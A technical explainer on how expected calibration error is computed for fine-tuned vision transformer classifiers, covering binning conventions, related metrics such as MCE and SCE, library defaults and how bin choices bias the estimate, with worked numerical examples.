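# Expected calibration error for fine-tuned vision transformers: how it is computed and where it misleads

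## Confidence and calibration in a fine-tuned image classifier

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. For each image, the classifier outputs a predicted class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs with confidence 0.9. Its confidence is accurate if 900 of those labels are right, and 20 percentage points too high if only 700 are. ECE averages such gaps over a test set. Researchers usually report it as a percentage, and lower is better.

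The match between confidence and accuracy matters whenever someone acts on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and in automated diagnosis, a doctor should take over the uncertain cases. Neither arrangement works if the network assigns 0.99 confidence to its mistakes.

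### From image to confidence

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches. With patches 16 pixels on each side, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original sizes, this vector also has 768 entries. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. All 197 vectors then pass through 12 transformer layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the whole sequence, then passes each vector separately through a small network. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token's vector, whose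 768 numbers are the image's final features.

The classification head turns the features into scores. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset with 37 breeds of cat and dog, the head is a single linear layer that multiplies the 768 features by a 768 × 37 matrix of weights. The result is one raw score for each breed, and these scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so a last step, the softmax, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

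$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier for three breeds might give an image logits of 3 for beagle, 1 for basset hound and 0 for pug. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The prediction is "beagle", and the confidence is the highest probability, 0.84. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

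A confidence of 0.84 from this formula need not mean an 84% chance of being right. Any link between the two comes from training, which minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Guo and colleagues describe how calibration can fail with a finite training set. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence on them. That higher confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

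### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A ViT needs a large number of training images to work well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained theirs on up to 303 million images, and when they used only the 1.3 million in standard ImageNet, their large model did worse than their base model. Hardly anyone has that much data for a particular task, so people usually fine-tune a pretrained model, that is, train it further on a smaller labelled set.

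The old head must be replaced because its classes don't match the new task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use a new linear layer whose weights all start at zero, so every logit is zero at the first step of fine-tuning. On the pets task, this gives each of the 37 breeds a probability of 1/37, or a confidence of 0.027 for every image. Any confidence above that level in the finished model comes from fine-tuning.

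The methods differ in what they train besides the head. Full fine-tuning updates all 86 million weights of a ViT-Base along with the head. It is often accurate, but it produces a separate full model for each task, and the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) says it also risks eroding what the model learned in pretraining. Head-only fine-tuning, or linear probing, freezes everything except the head, which leaves 28,453 parameters to train for the 37 pet breeds.

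Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) sits between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, but it applies to any network built from weight matrices. It freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

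The rank $r$ is small, sometimes 1 or 2. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 2, $B$ and $A$ together hold 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. After training, $BA$ can be added into $W_0$ so that the model runs at its original speed.

Prompt tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and changes the input sequence. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) inserts extra learned vectors among the patch vectors, either before the first layer only or before every layer, and trains them together with the head. Fifty such vectors at each of the 12 layers add about 460,000 parameters, or 0.53% of the parameter count of a ViT-Base. Similar terms can refer to other methods. "Visual prompting" often means a learned change to the image's pixels, and for models that match images with text, "prompt tuning"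 has often meant learned vectors on the text side.

Methods that train only a small number of parameters can be more accurate than full fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues found that training prompts at every layer beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks, although head-only training fell well behind on most. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025) compared methods on DTD, a set of texture photographs in 47 classes. Their ViT reached 71.38% accuracy with head-only training, 75.32% with full fine-tuning and 77.02% with LoRA. With pixel-level prompting, every model they tested classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, but the ViT's test accuracy was 62.13%. They did not measure calibration, but further training under these conditions can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

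DTD has 1,880 test images, so LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning in that comparison amounts to 32 photographs. Test sets of this size are common because people fine-tune when labelled images for their task are scarce or need an expert to label, and the test images come from the same supply. Among the datasets that Jia and colleagues used, Pets has 3,669 test images, Oxford Flowers has 6,149 (about 60 for each of its 102 species), and a task of judging distance in street scenes has 711. Some test sets are larger, mostly where a computer generates the images or a hospital programme has collected them for years, but a few thousand images is typical. That is often tolerable for measuring accuracy, but calibration is harder to estimate from the same images because it requires a separate accuracy at each level of confidence.

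### What it means to be calibrated

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier has top-label calibration if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1]$$

A classifier is calibrated if its prediction is right for 80% of the images on which its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other confidence level. This condition applies to groups of predictions, not to single ones. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who gives a 0.7 chance of rain. Nobody can tell from that day's weather whether 0.7 was the true chance, but anyone can count how many of the days with a 0.7 forecast were wet.

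Papers use different names for the condition above. Guo and colleagues call it perfect calibration. Others, including Gupta and Ramdas, and Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) in *Beyond temperature scaling*, call it confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label calibration" for a stricter property, in which the condition must hold separately for each predicted label, so that predictions of "beagle" at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and so are predictions of "pug" at 0.8.

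A much stronger condition covers the whole vector of probabilities. If $g(X)$ is the vector that the classifier outputs for image $X$, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid g(X) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } q$$

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial classifier that has perfect top-label calibration but predicts the wrong class probabilities. It has three classes and six equally common outputs, which are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so its confidence is always 0.6. The true chance of the top class is 0.5 for two of the outputs, 0.6 for two and 0.7 for two, which averages to 0.6. Yet when the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the true chances are (0.7, 0.0, 0.3), so the second class never occurs despite its predicted probability of 0.1.

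In another of their examples, one classifier gives an image 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "person", and a second gives 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "animal". The two outputs are identical under a measure based on the top class, though a car might need to respond to them differently. But the stronger condition is close to untestable, because checking it requires many images with the same or nearly the same output vector. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes, far below the 37 in a pet classifier. Top-label calibration reduces each prediction to one number and a right or wrong answer, so a test set of ordinary size can at least begin to measure it.

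### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

A classifier is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident where it is lower. The standard way to show this is a reliability diagram, which groups test predictions into bins by confidence (for example, 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Overconfident bins fall below the diagonal and underconfident bins fall above it.

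A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, and this number can vary widely between points. Gupta and Ramdas plotted one for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that predates ViTs, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. Nearly 92% of the predictions had confidence above 0.9, so most of the diagram was based on only about 800 of the 10,000 test images. Careful plots therefore include a histogram of the confidences.

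If the diagram shows overconfidence throughout, temperature scaling is a simple fix. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. For the dog with logits 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The order of the logits stays the same, so the prediction is still "beagle" and the model's accuracy does not change. To choose $T$, one takes labelled images that were not used in training and finds the value that maximizes the likelihood of the true classes. Fitting this one number takes a fraction of a second.

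Temperature scaling can raise a model's confidence as well as lower it. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) tried a range of temperatures on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, without fine-tuning it. ECE improved at a temperature near 0.5, which suggests that the original confidence was too low, and quickly got worse at higher temperatures as the model became underconfident. A single temperature cannot lower the confidence on some images and raise it on others. Fitting the temperature $T$ also uses up labelled data. In VTAB-1k, a common benchmark with 1,000 training images for each task, the usual procedure sets aside 200 of them to choose the training settings and then retrains on all 1,000, which leaves none for fitting $T$ unless the experimenter holds some back.

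### Where ECE came from

Vaicenavicius and colleagues trace reliability diagrams to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977, and the early literature was about evaluating forecasters, including weather forecasters. ECE came much later, as a way to summarize the diagram in one number. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) used it to score a new method of correcting probabilities on problems with two outcomes. They sorted predictions into ten bins by the probability of the positive outcome, not by top-label confidence, and compared that probability with how often the outcome occurred.

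Two years later, Guo and colleagues extended the measure to classifiers with many classes, replacing the positive-class probability with the confidence of the predicted class and using 15 bins. The paper became famous for its results, which contrasted with a 2005 study that had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. Across most of their datasets and networks, ECE before any correction was between 4 and 10%. For two of the image datasets, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, much as people now fine-tune ViTs, and ECE was 9.19% on bird species and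 4.3% on car models.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" links poor calibration to deeper and wider networks, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker penalties on large weights, but does not claim that these factors cause it. Late in training, the ResNet's error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the likelihood it assigned to the true labels also fell, so its calibration worsened even as its accuracy improved.

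All of this describes the networks of 2017. The image models were convolutional, most of them trained from scratch on the dataset in question, and the ViT did not yet exist. Whether a pretrained transformer shares their overconfidence has to be measured separately. ECE itself is still in use. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists several papers that criticise it and several that continue to use it, and *M-PFT* (2026), on prompt tuning for models such as CLIP, reports average ECE alongside average accuracy as its main result.

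## How binned ECE is computed

No real network meets the condition for top-label calibration exactly, so a measure of miscalibration has to describe how far the network departs from it. At every confidence level there is some gap between the confidence and the chance of being right. The true calibration error is the average of this gap over the whole population of images:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\big|\,\Big]$$

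Confidence levels that occur often count for more in this average. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, point out that the result therefore depends on both the distribution of a model's confidences and the curve that relates confidence to accuracy. One of their example curves has accuracy $c^2$ at confidence $c$, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A model with this curve has a small true calibration error if nearly all its confidences are close to 1, and a large one if many are near 0.5.

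A test set cannot provide the probability in the formula. Measuring the accuracy at a confidence of 0.8137 would require many images with exactly that confidence, and almost no two images share a confidence. The main exception is at the top of the range, where some confidences are rounded to exactly 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) states the problem formally by saying that the formula "conditions on a null event", meaning an event of probability zero.

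Calibration error has to be measured on groups of images with similar confidence, because the accuracy on a single image is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and all its confidences are very close to 0.8. The gap between confidence and accuracy on each image would be about 0.2 for the 80% it classifies correctly and about 0.8 for the other 20%. These gaps average about 0.32, even though the model's true calibration error is zero.

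### The formula and the algorithm

Binned ECE does this pooling with $M$ bins. If $B_m$ is the set of test images in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of test images, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of the bin's images that the model classifies correctly and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. The calculation has six steps:

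1. Run the model on all $n$ test images. For image $i$, record the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and a mark $c_i$, which is 1 if the predicted class is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins. In the usual version, each has width $1/M$.
3. Put each image into the bin that contains its confidence.
4. In every bin that holds any images, average the confidences and average the marks.
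5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages and multiply it by the bin's share of the images.
6. Add up the results. Empty bins contribute nothing.

The bin sizes cancel when one writes out the averages, which gives a second form of the same formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big|\sum_{i \in B_m} (\hat{p}_i - c_i)\Big|$$

Without the absolute value signs, the ECE sum would be the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The two are equal if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

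Despite its name, binned ECE is only an estimate of the expected calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues prefer to read the first "E" as "Estimated".

### A worked example

Take 1,000 test images and five equal-width bins. The model classifies 804 of the images correctly.

| Bin | Images | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
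| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 45 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.0070 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 93 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.0135 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 700 | 651 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.0280 |
| All | 1,000 | 804 | 0.8535 | 0.804 | | 0.0495 |

ECE is 0.0495, or 4.95%. The top bin contributes more than half of this because it holds 70% of the images, even though its gap is less than half as large as the gap in the bin below it.

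The signed gap, 0.8535 − 0.804 = 0.0495, equals ECE because every occupied bin is overconfident. If the model had classified 18 images correctly in the 0.2 to 0.4 bin instead of 15, that bin would have an accuracy of 0.36 and be underconfident by 0.04. The signed gap would fall to 0.0465 because overall accuracy would be closer to mean confidence, but ECE would rise to 0.0505.

### Choices that change the number

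The formula leaves a good deal open. According to Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, the original 2015 definition was ambiguous both about the bins and about what to do with more than two classes, and later authors and programmers settled these matters in different ways. The same five bins from the example give quite different values under different conventions:

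| Convention | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Absolute gaps from mean confidence (the usual ECE) | 0.0495 |
| Squared gaps, then the square root | 0.0533 |
| Absolute gaps from the bin's midpoint | 0.0380 |
| Average over non-empty bins, ignoring their sizes | 0.0550 |
| Largest gap in any bin | 0.0900 |

#### Bins

Equal-mass binning changes step 2 by sorting the images by confidence and cutting the sorted list into $M$ groups of the same size, or as close to it as possible. With the 3,669 test images of Pets and 15 bins, nine bins hold 245 images and six hold 244. The weights are nearly equal, so ECE is nearly the plain average of the gaps. The bin edges depend on the model's confidences, so two models tested on the same images have different bins.

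In the worked example, five equal-mass bins would hold 200 images each, and the 700 images of the top bin would spread over four of them. Computing the new ECE would require each image's confidence, which the table doesn't give. According to Nixon and colleagues, the main reason to use equal mass is that networks are usually very confident, so with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two typically account for most of the ECE. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images, uses equal-mass bins to avoid the empty high-confidence bins that equal widths can produce when one class is much rarer than the other.

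ECE also depends on the number of bins. For a given set of predictions, splitting a bin in two can raise ECE or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because gaps that cancelled inside the larger bin may no longer cancel. In the example, merging all five bins into one would still give 0.0495, since no gaps cancel. Both the number and placement of bins can bias the estimate away from the true calibration error.

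Every confidence must fall into exactly one bin, so the code also needs a rule for values on an edge. Guo and colleagues close their bins on the right, so bin $m$ covers confidences greater than $(m-1)/M$ and at most $m/M$. Other papers close them on the left. *MedML*, which predicts the severity of COVID-19 in children, uses bins that run from 0 to just under 0.1, from 0.1 to just under 0.2, and so on.

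Few confidences fall exactly on an inner edge, so which side of a bin is closed rarely matters there, but it can matter at 0 and 1. If every bin is open on the right, images with a confidence of exactly 1 belong to no bin, and the sum omits them unless the code handles them separately. If every bin is open on the left, the bins leave out 0 instead. This is harmless for top-label confidence, which cannot be lower than $1/K$, but it can lose predictions in measures that use the probability of every class. The example on PyHealth's *calibration* page, which documents a library for medical data, avoids both problems by closing the first bin at both ends and the second on the right.

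In a two-class task, the confidence of the predicted class is at least 0.5, so seven of 15 equal-width bins are always empty. Some software instead bins the probability of the positive class, as Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues did in 2015. The function's name does not always show which probability it bins, so anyone with a two-class task should check the code.

#### Gaps

One can square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Roelofs and colleagues write both versions as one formula with an exponent $p$:

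$$\text{ECE}_p = \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the usual ECE, and $p = 2$ gives the root mean square version, which is always at least as large. Squaring shifts weight towards the worst-calibrated bins. In the example, the 0.6 to 0.8 bin contributes 27% of the ordinary ECE but 43% of the sum of squares. Roelofs and colleagues use $p = 2$ in their experiments because they argue that extremely poor calibration tends to do more harm in applications. Nixon and colleagues also recommend it.

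The gap is usually measured between a bin's accuracy and its mean confidence, but some reliability diagrams use the bin's midpoint instead of the mean. *MedML* uses the midpoint in its plot and the mean in its ECE. In the worked example, the top bin has an accuracy of 0.93, so it looks underconfident by 0.03 when compared with its midpoint of 0.9, but it is overconfident by 0.04 when compared with its mean confidence of 0.97.

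Using more bins reduces the error from substituting a bin's midpoint for its mean confidence, but doesn't remove it. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.967. If a model has a mean confidence of 0.999 in that bin and is right 99.9% of the time, the midpoint rule gives a gap of 0.032 instead of zero. Fine-tuned models often put most of their predictions in that bin, so most of that error would go into the ECE.

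Roelofs and colleagues describe another version, which compares each image's confidence with the accuracy of its bin and averages the gaps over all images. If the top bin has an accuracy of 0.93, an image with a confidence of 0.85 is 0.08 below it, and one with a confidence of 0.99 is 0.06 above it. The usual ECE averages the confidences in each bin first, so these two gaps partly cancel. The per-image version therefore always gives a value at least as high.

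### Maximum calibration error

Guo and colleagues suggest that in high-risk applications, people may care more about the worst gap than about the average one. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap over the bins:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m \in \{1,\dots,M\}} \big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

In the worked example, MCE is 0.09, from the 0.6 to 0.8 bin. The number of images in a bin does not affect this maximum. Suppose the test set had one more image that the model classified correctly with a confidence of 0.19. This image would be alone in the lowest bin, with a gap of 0.81. MCE would rise from 0.09 to 0.81, while ECE would rise only from 0.0495 to 0.0503.

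Something similar seems to happen in published results. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE and MCE for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. One method it compares, O-TPT, adjusts the text prompt separately for each test image. On Caltech101, a general set of object photographs, O-TPT has an ECE of 3.80% and an MCE of 86.10%. If both figures come from the same bins, the bin with the 86-point gap holds at most 4.4% of the images, since a larger bin would by itself push ECE above 3.80%. An MCE is hard to interpret without the number of images in its bin.

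### Class-wise calibration error

ECE ignores every probability except the highest one. A doctor may also care about the second or third most likely disease, as Nixon and colleagues point out. Their static calibration error (SCE) covers all the classes:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_{m,k}}{n}\,\big|\,\text{conf}_{m,k} - \text{acc}_{m,k}\,\big|$$

For the class "beagle", SCE sorts the predicted beagle probabilities of all test images, including those of cats, into $M$ bins. Here $n_{m,k}$ is the number of images in bin $m$ for class $k$, $\text{conf}_{m,k}$ is their mean probability for that class, and $\text{acc}_{m,k}$ is the fraction of them that belong to it. SCE does this for every class and averages the results. On Pets, each of the 3,669 test images is counted 37 times, once per class, for a total of 135,753 probabilities. With unlimited data and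 bins, SCE is zero exactly when the probabilities for each class are calibrated, a guarantee that ECE doesn't give.

SCE values are small compared with ECE values, mostly because SCE divides by the number of classes, $K$. The gap in a bin cannot exceed the sum of its mean probability and its class frequency. The $K$ probabilities of an image add up to 1, and each image has one true class, so the double sum can be at most 2. Dividing by $K$ limits SCE to $2/K$, which is 20% with ten classes and 0.5% with 397.

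The results of Jang and colleagues follow this pattern. For O-TPT, they list an ECE of 12.98% and an SCE of 6.58% on EuroSAT, which has 10 classes, and 4.93% and 0.12% on SUN397, which has 397. Comparing SCE between datasets with different numbers of classes, or averaging it over them, therefore makes little sense. The limit is also useful for catching errors. On Stanford Cars, with 196 classes, SCE cannot exceed 1.02%, but the paper lists 1.07% for O-TPT. The other methods compared there have 0.22% to 0.25%, so 1.07% is probably a misprint.

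"Class-wise" can also refer to a measure that uses only the top-label confidences but bins them separately for each class. Nixon and colleagues computed this version for an ImageNet classifier and got 0.2237, compared with an ordinary ECE of 0.0669. Some of that difference may come from having far fewer images in each bin, since the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. Another variant leaves out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, because they can otherwise dominate the result when there are many classes.

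The abbreviations alone don't identify which measure a paper used. Nixon and colleagues use ACE to mean adaptive calibration error, a class-wise measure with equal-mass bins. In the R calibration package documented in Marinho (2026), *Package {probcal}*, the function `ace()` returns average calibration error, which is the unweighted mean gap over non-empty equal-width bins. This convention gives 0.0550 in the worked example.

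### Software defaults and published settings

TorchMetrics is a widely used metrics library for PyTorch, which many people use to fine-tune ViTs. According to its *Calibration Error* page, it uses 15 equal-width bins by default and averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and mean confidence. The `norm` argument selects this average (`l1`), the root mean square gap (`l2`) or the largest gap (`max`).

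The page includes an example with four images, three classes and three bins, which is small enough to check by hand. The highest probabilities are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, and only the last two predictions are correct. Three images fall in the middle bin, with a mean confidence of 0.567 and an accuracy of 0.333, so the gap is 0.233. The fourth is alone in the top bin, with a gap of 0.1. ECE is 0.75 × 0.233 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.2. The page lists 0.2000 for `l1`, 0.2082 for `l2` and 0.2333 for `max`, so anyone who writes their own code can easily test it against these values.

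The two-class function instead bins the positive-class probability, although its description also has the heading "top-label". Its example has five cases with positive-class probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and only the last three are positive. With two bins, the ECE is 0.29 whether the bins use positive-class probability or top-label confidence. But the page gives the largest gap as 0.3167, which matches only the positive-class probability. With top-label confidence, all five cases would fall in the upper bin and the largest gap would be 0.29.

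TorchMetrics accepts either probabilities or logits, and applies the softmax only if some values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If all the logits lie inside that range, it treats them as probabilities. This can happen early in fine-tuning, when a head initialized at zero still produces small logits. Logits of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would count as a confidence of 0.9, whereas the softmax gives 0.47. It is safer to apply the softmax before passing the outputs to TorchMetrics.

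Other libraries have different default bin counts. TorchUncertainty uses 10 bins for *CalibrationError* and 15 for *ClasswiseCalibrationError*, while PyHealth uses 20. The same predictions can therefore give a different ECE in each library with default settings.

Published studies differ in the number and type of bins they use. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice, and Guo and colleagues use them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which compares older and newer image models, uses 15 equal-mass bins. Minderer and colleagues, who also studied pretrained image models, use 100 equal-mass bins.

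| Source | Number of bins | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 15 | equal width |
| Hekler and colleagues | 15 | equal mass |
| Minderer and colleagues | 100 | equal mass |
| TorchMetrics, default | 15 | equal width |
| TorchUncertainty, default | 10 | equal width |
| PyHealth, default | 20 | equal width |

ImageNet is large enough that each of a hundred bins still holds many images. Its validation set has 50,000 images, of which Minderer and colleagues keep 80% for measurement, so each bin holds 400. Hekler and colleagues keep 90% and use 15 bins, so each holds 3,000. On Pets, a hundred equal-mass bins would hold only 36 or 37 images each. Minderer and colleagues computed 28 variants of their calibration measures and found that their main results held for other versions of ECE.

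Even papers that state their bin settings can be unclear about them. Hekler and colleagues specify equal-mass bins where they present their results, but their methods section describes "equally spaced" bins, which normally means equal width. Jang and colleagues give the formula for ECE with $B$ bins but no value for $B$ beside it. They also report a version with adaptive bins, which ranks two methods differently on Food101, a set of food photographs. O-TPT has a lower ECE than their own method (1.46% against 1.92%) but a higher adaptive ECE (4.81% against 1.98%). Without the bin settings, a reader cannot work out why the order changes.

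Differences in units also cause confusion. Guo and colleagues report ECE as a percentage, while Hekler and colleagues report it as a fraction. Jang and colleagues use percentages but omit the percent sign, so their SCE of 0.12 on SUN397 means 0.12%, not 12%.

### What a paper must state

To reproduce an ECE, a reader needs to know the number of bins, where they are placed, and which bin includes a value that falls on an edge. The reader also needs to know whether the gaps are absolute or squared, whether they are measured from the mean confidence or the bin's midpoint, and whether the measure covers the predicted class or all classes. A paper can state most of this in one sentence: "We report top-label ECE in percent, using absolute gaps from mean confidence in 15 equal-width bins, closed on the right, on the 3,669 test images of Pets." If the calculation used a library's defaults, the paper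 should name the library and its version, since defaults can change.

The reader also needs to know which predictions went into the calculation. Authors who use temperature scaling should say so and give the number of images on which they fitted the temperature. Those images must not be in the test set. Minderer and colleagues, for example, fit the temperature on a random 20% of the ImageNet validation images and measure ECE on the rest.

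ECE also depends on how results are combined. With fixed bins, the size-weighted average of several batches' ECEs is at least as high as the ECE of all their images together, because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel across batches. Code that averages over batches therefore tends to overstate ECE. Averaging can still be a deliberate choice, as in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which computes calibration on each held-out part of its data and then averages the results. The share of cancer cases differs between the parts, and pooling them would let overestimates in one cancel underestimates in another. A paper with several training runs should likewise say whether it averages the runs' ECEs or averages their predictions first.

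Authors can help readers most by publishing their model's predictions. For any top-label measure, a file with two columns is enough, with each prediction's confidence and whether it was right. For Pets, that file would have 3,669 rows, and anyone could use it to recompute ECE with different bins. Class-wise measures need all 37 probabilities and the true class for each image, but the file would still be small.

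## How the number and placement of bins change the result

ECE can underestimate the true calibration error even when the test set is large enough to make the accuracy in every bin exact. Each bin averages over many confidence levels, and if the model is overconfident at some and underconfident at others, the gaps partly cancel. This downward error is called binning bias. On a real test set, the accuracy in each bin is also noisy, which tends to raise ECE.

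### Splitting a bin

Let $d_i = \hat{p}_i - c_i$ be the confidence on image $i$ minus its mark of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). A bin $B$ contributes $|\sum_{i \in B} d_i|/n$ to ECE. Now cut $B$ into two parts, $B'$ and $B''$. The triangle inequality, $|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$, gives

$$\Big|\sum_{i \in B} d_i\Big| = \Big|\sum_{i \in B'} d_i + \sum_{i \in B''} d_i\Big| \le \Big|\sum_{i \in B'} d_i\Big| + \Big|\sum_{i \in B''} d_i\Big|$$

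Splitting a bin in two can never lower ECE, because the two parts together contribute at least as much as the original bin and the other bins stay the same. This holds for bins of any kind and test sets of any size. ECE stays the same unless one part is overconfident on average and the other is underconfident. In that case, ECE rises by $2/n$ times the smaller of the two parts' summed differences between confidence and correctness, ignoring signs, where $n$ is the number of test images and correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

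In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the top bin held 700 images with a mean confidence of 0.97. Suppose it contains two groups:

| Group | Images | Correct | Sum of confidences | Confidences minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.85 | 100 | 95 | 85 | −10 |
| Confidence 0.99 | 600 | 556 | 594 | +38 |
| Whole bin | 700 | 651 | 679 | +28 |

The model is underconfident on the first group, where its accuracy is 0.95, and overconfident on the second. The two groups contribute 28/1,000 = 0.028 to ECE in a single bin and (10 + 38)/1,000 = 0.048 in separate bins. Splitting the bin therefore raises ECE from 0.0495 to 0.0695, although the predictions have not changed. Using ten equal-width bins instead of five would make the same split, at 0.9. It would also split the other bins, which cannot lower ECE, so the ten-bin value is at least 0.0695.

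### From one bin to one image per bin

With a single bin, ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap, which is the lowest value any set of bins can give. In the example, it is 0.0495. If every image has its own bin, ECE is the mean of $|c_i - \hat{p}_i|$, which is about 0.207 in the example if every image has the mean confidence of its group. The ECE of the same 1,000 predictions can therefore vary between these two values depending on the bins.

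The upper value is a poor measure of calibration, since the perfectly calibrated model described earlier, with all its confidences near 0.8, gets 0.32 this way. With unlimited data, however, even a very narrow bin holds many images, so repeated splitting brings ECE up towards the true calibration error and never past it. To see why, let $g(p)$ be the confidence $p$ minus the true accuracy at that confidence. A bin's gap is the absolute value of the average of $g$ over the bin, while the true calibration error is the average of $|g|$, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove this bound for every set of bins, and for squared gaps too.

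Binning adds no bias if the calibration gap $g$ has the same sign throughout each bin, even if its size varies a lot. *V-ECE* (2026), which replaces the bins with a fitted model of accuracy, has a similar result. With absolute gaps, its estimate is exact if the fitted model gets the sign of the gap right everywhere. Where the sign is wrong, the error is proportional to the size of the gap there.

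For any bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. All the predicted probabilities in this case are close to 0.5. Within each bin, the predicted event always happens at the lower probabilities and never at the higher ones, in proportions that make its frequency equal the bin's average predicted probability.

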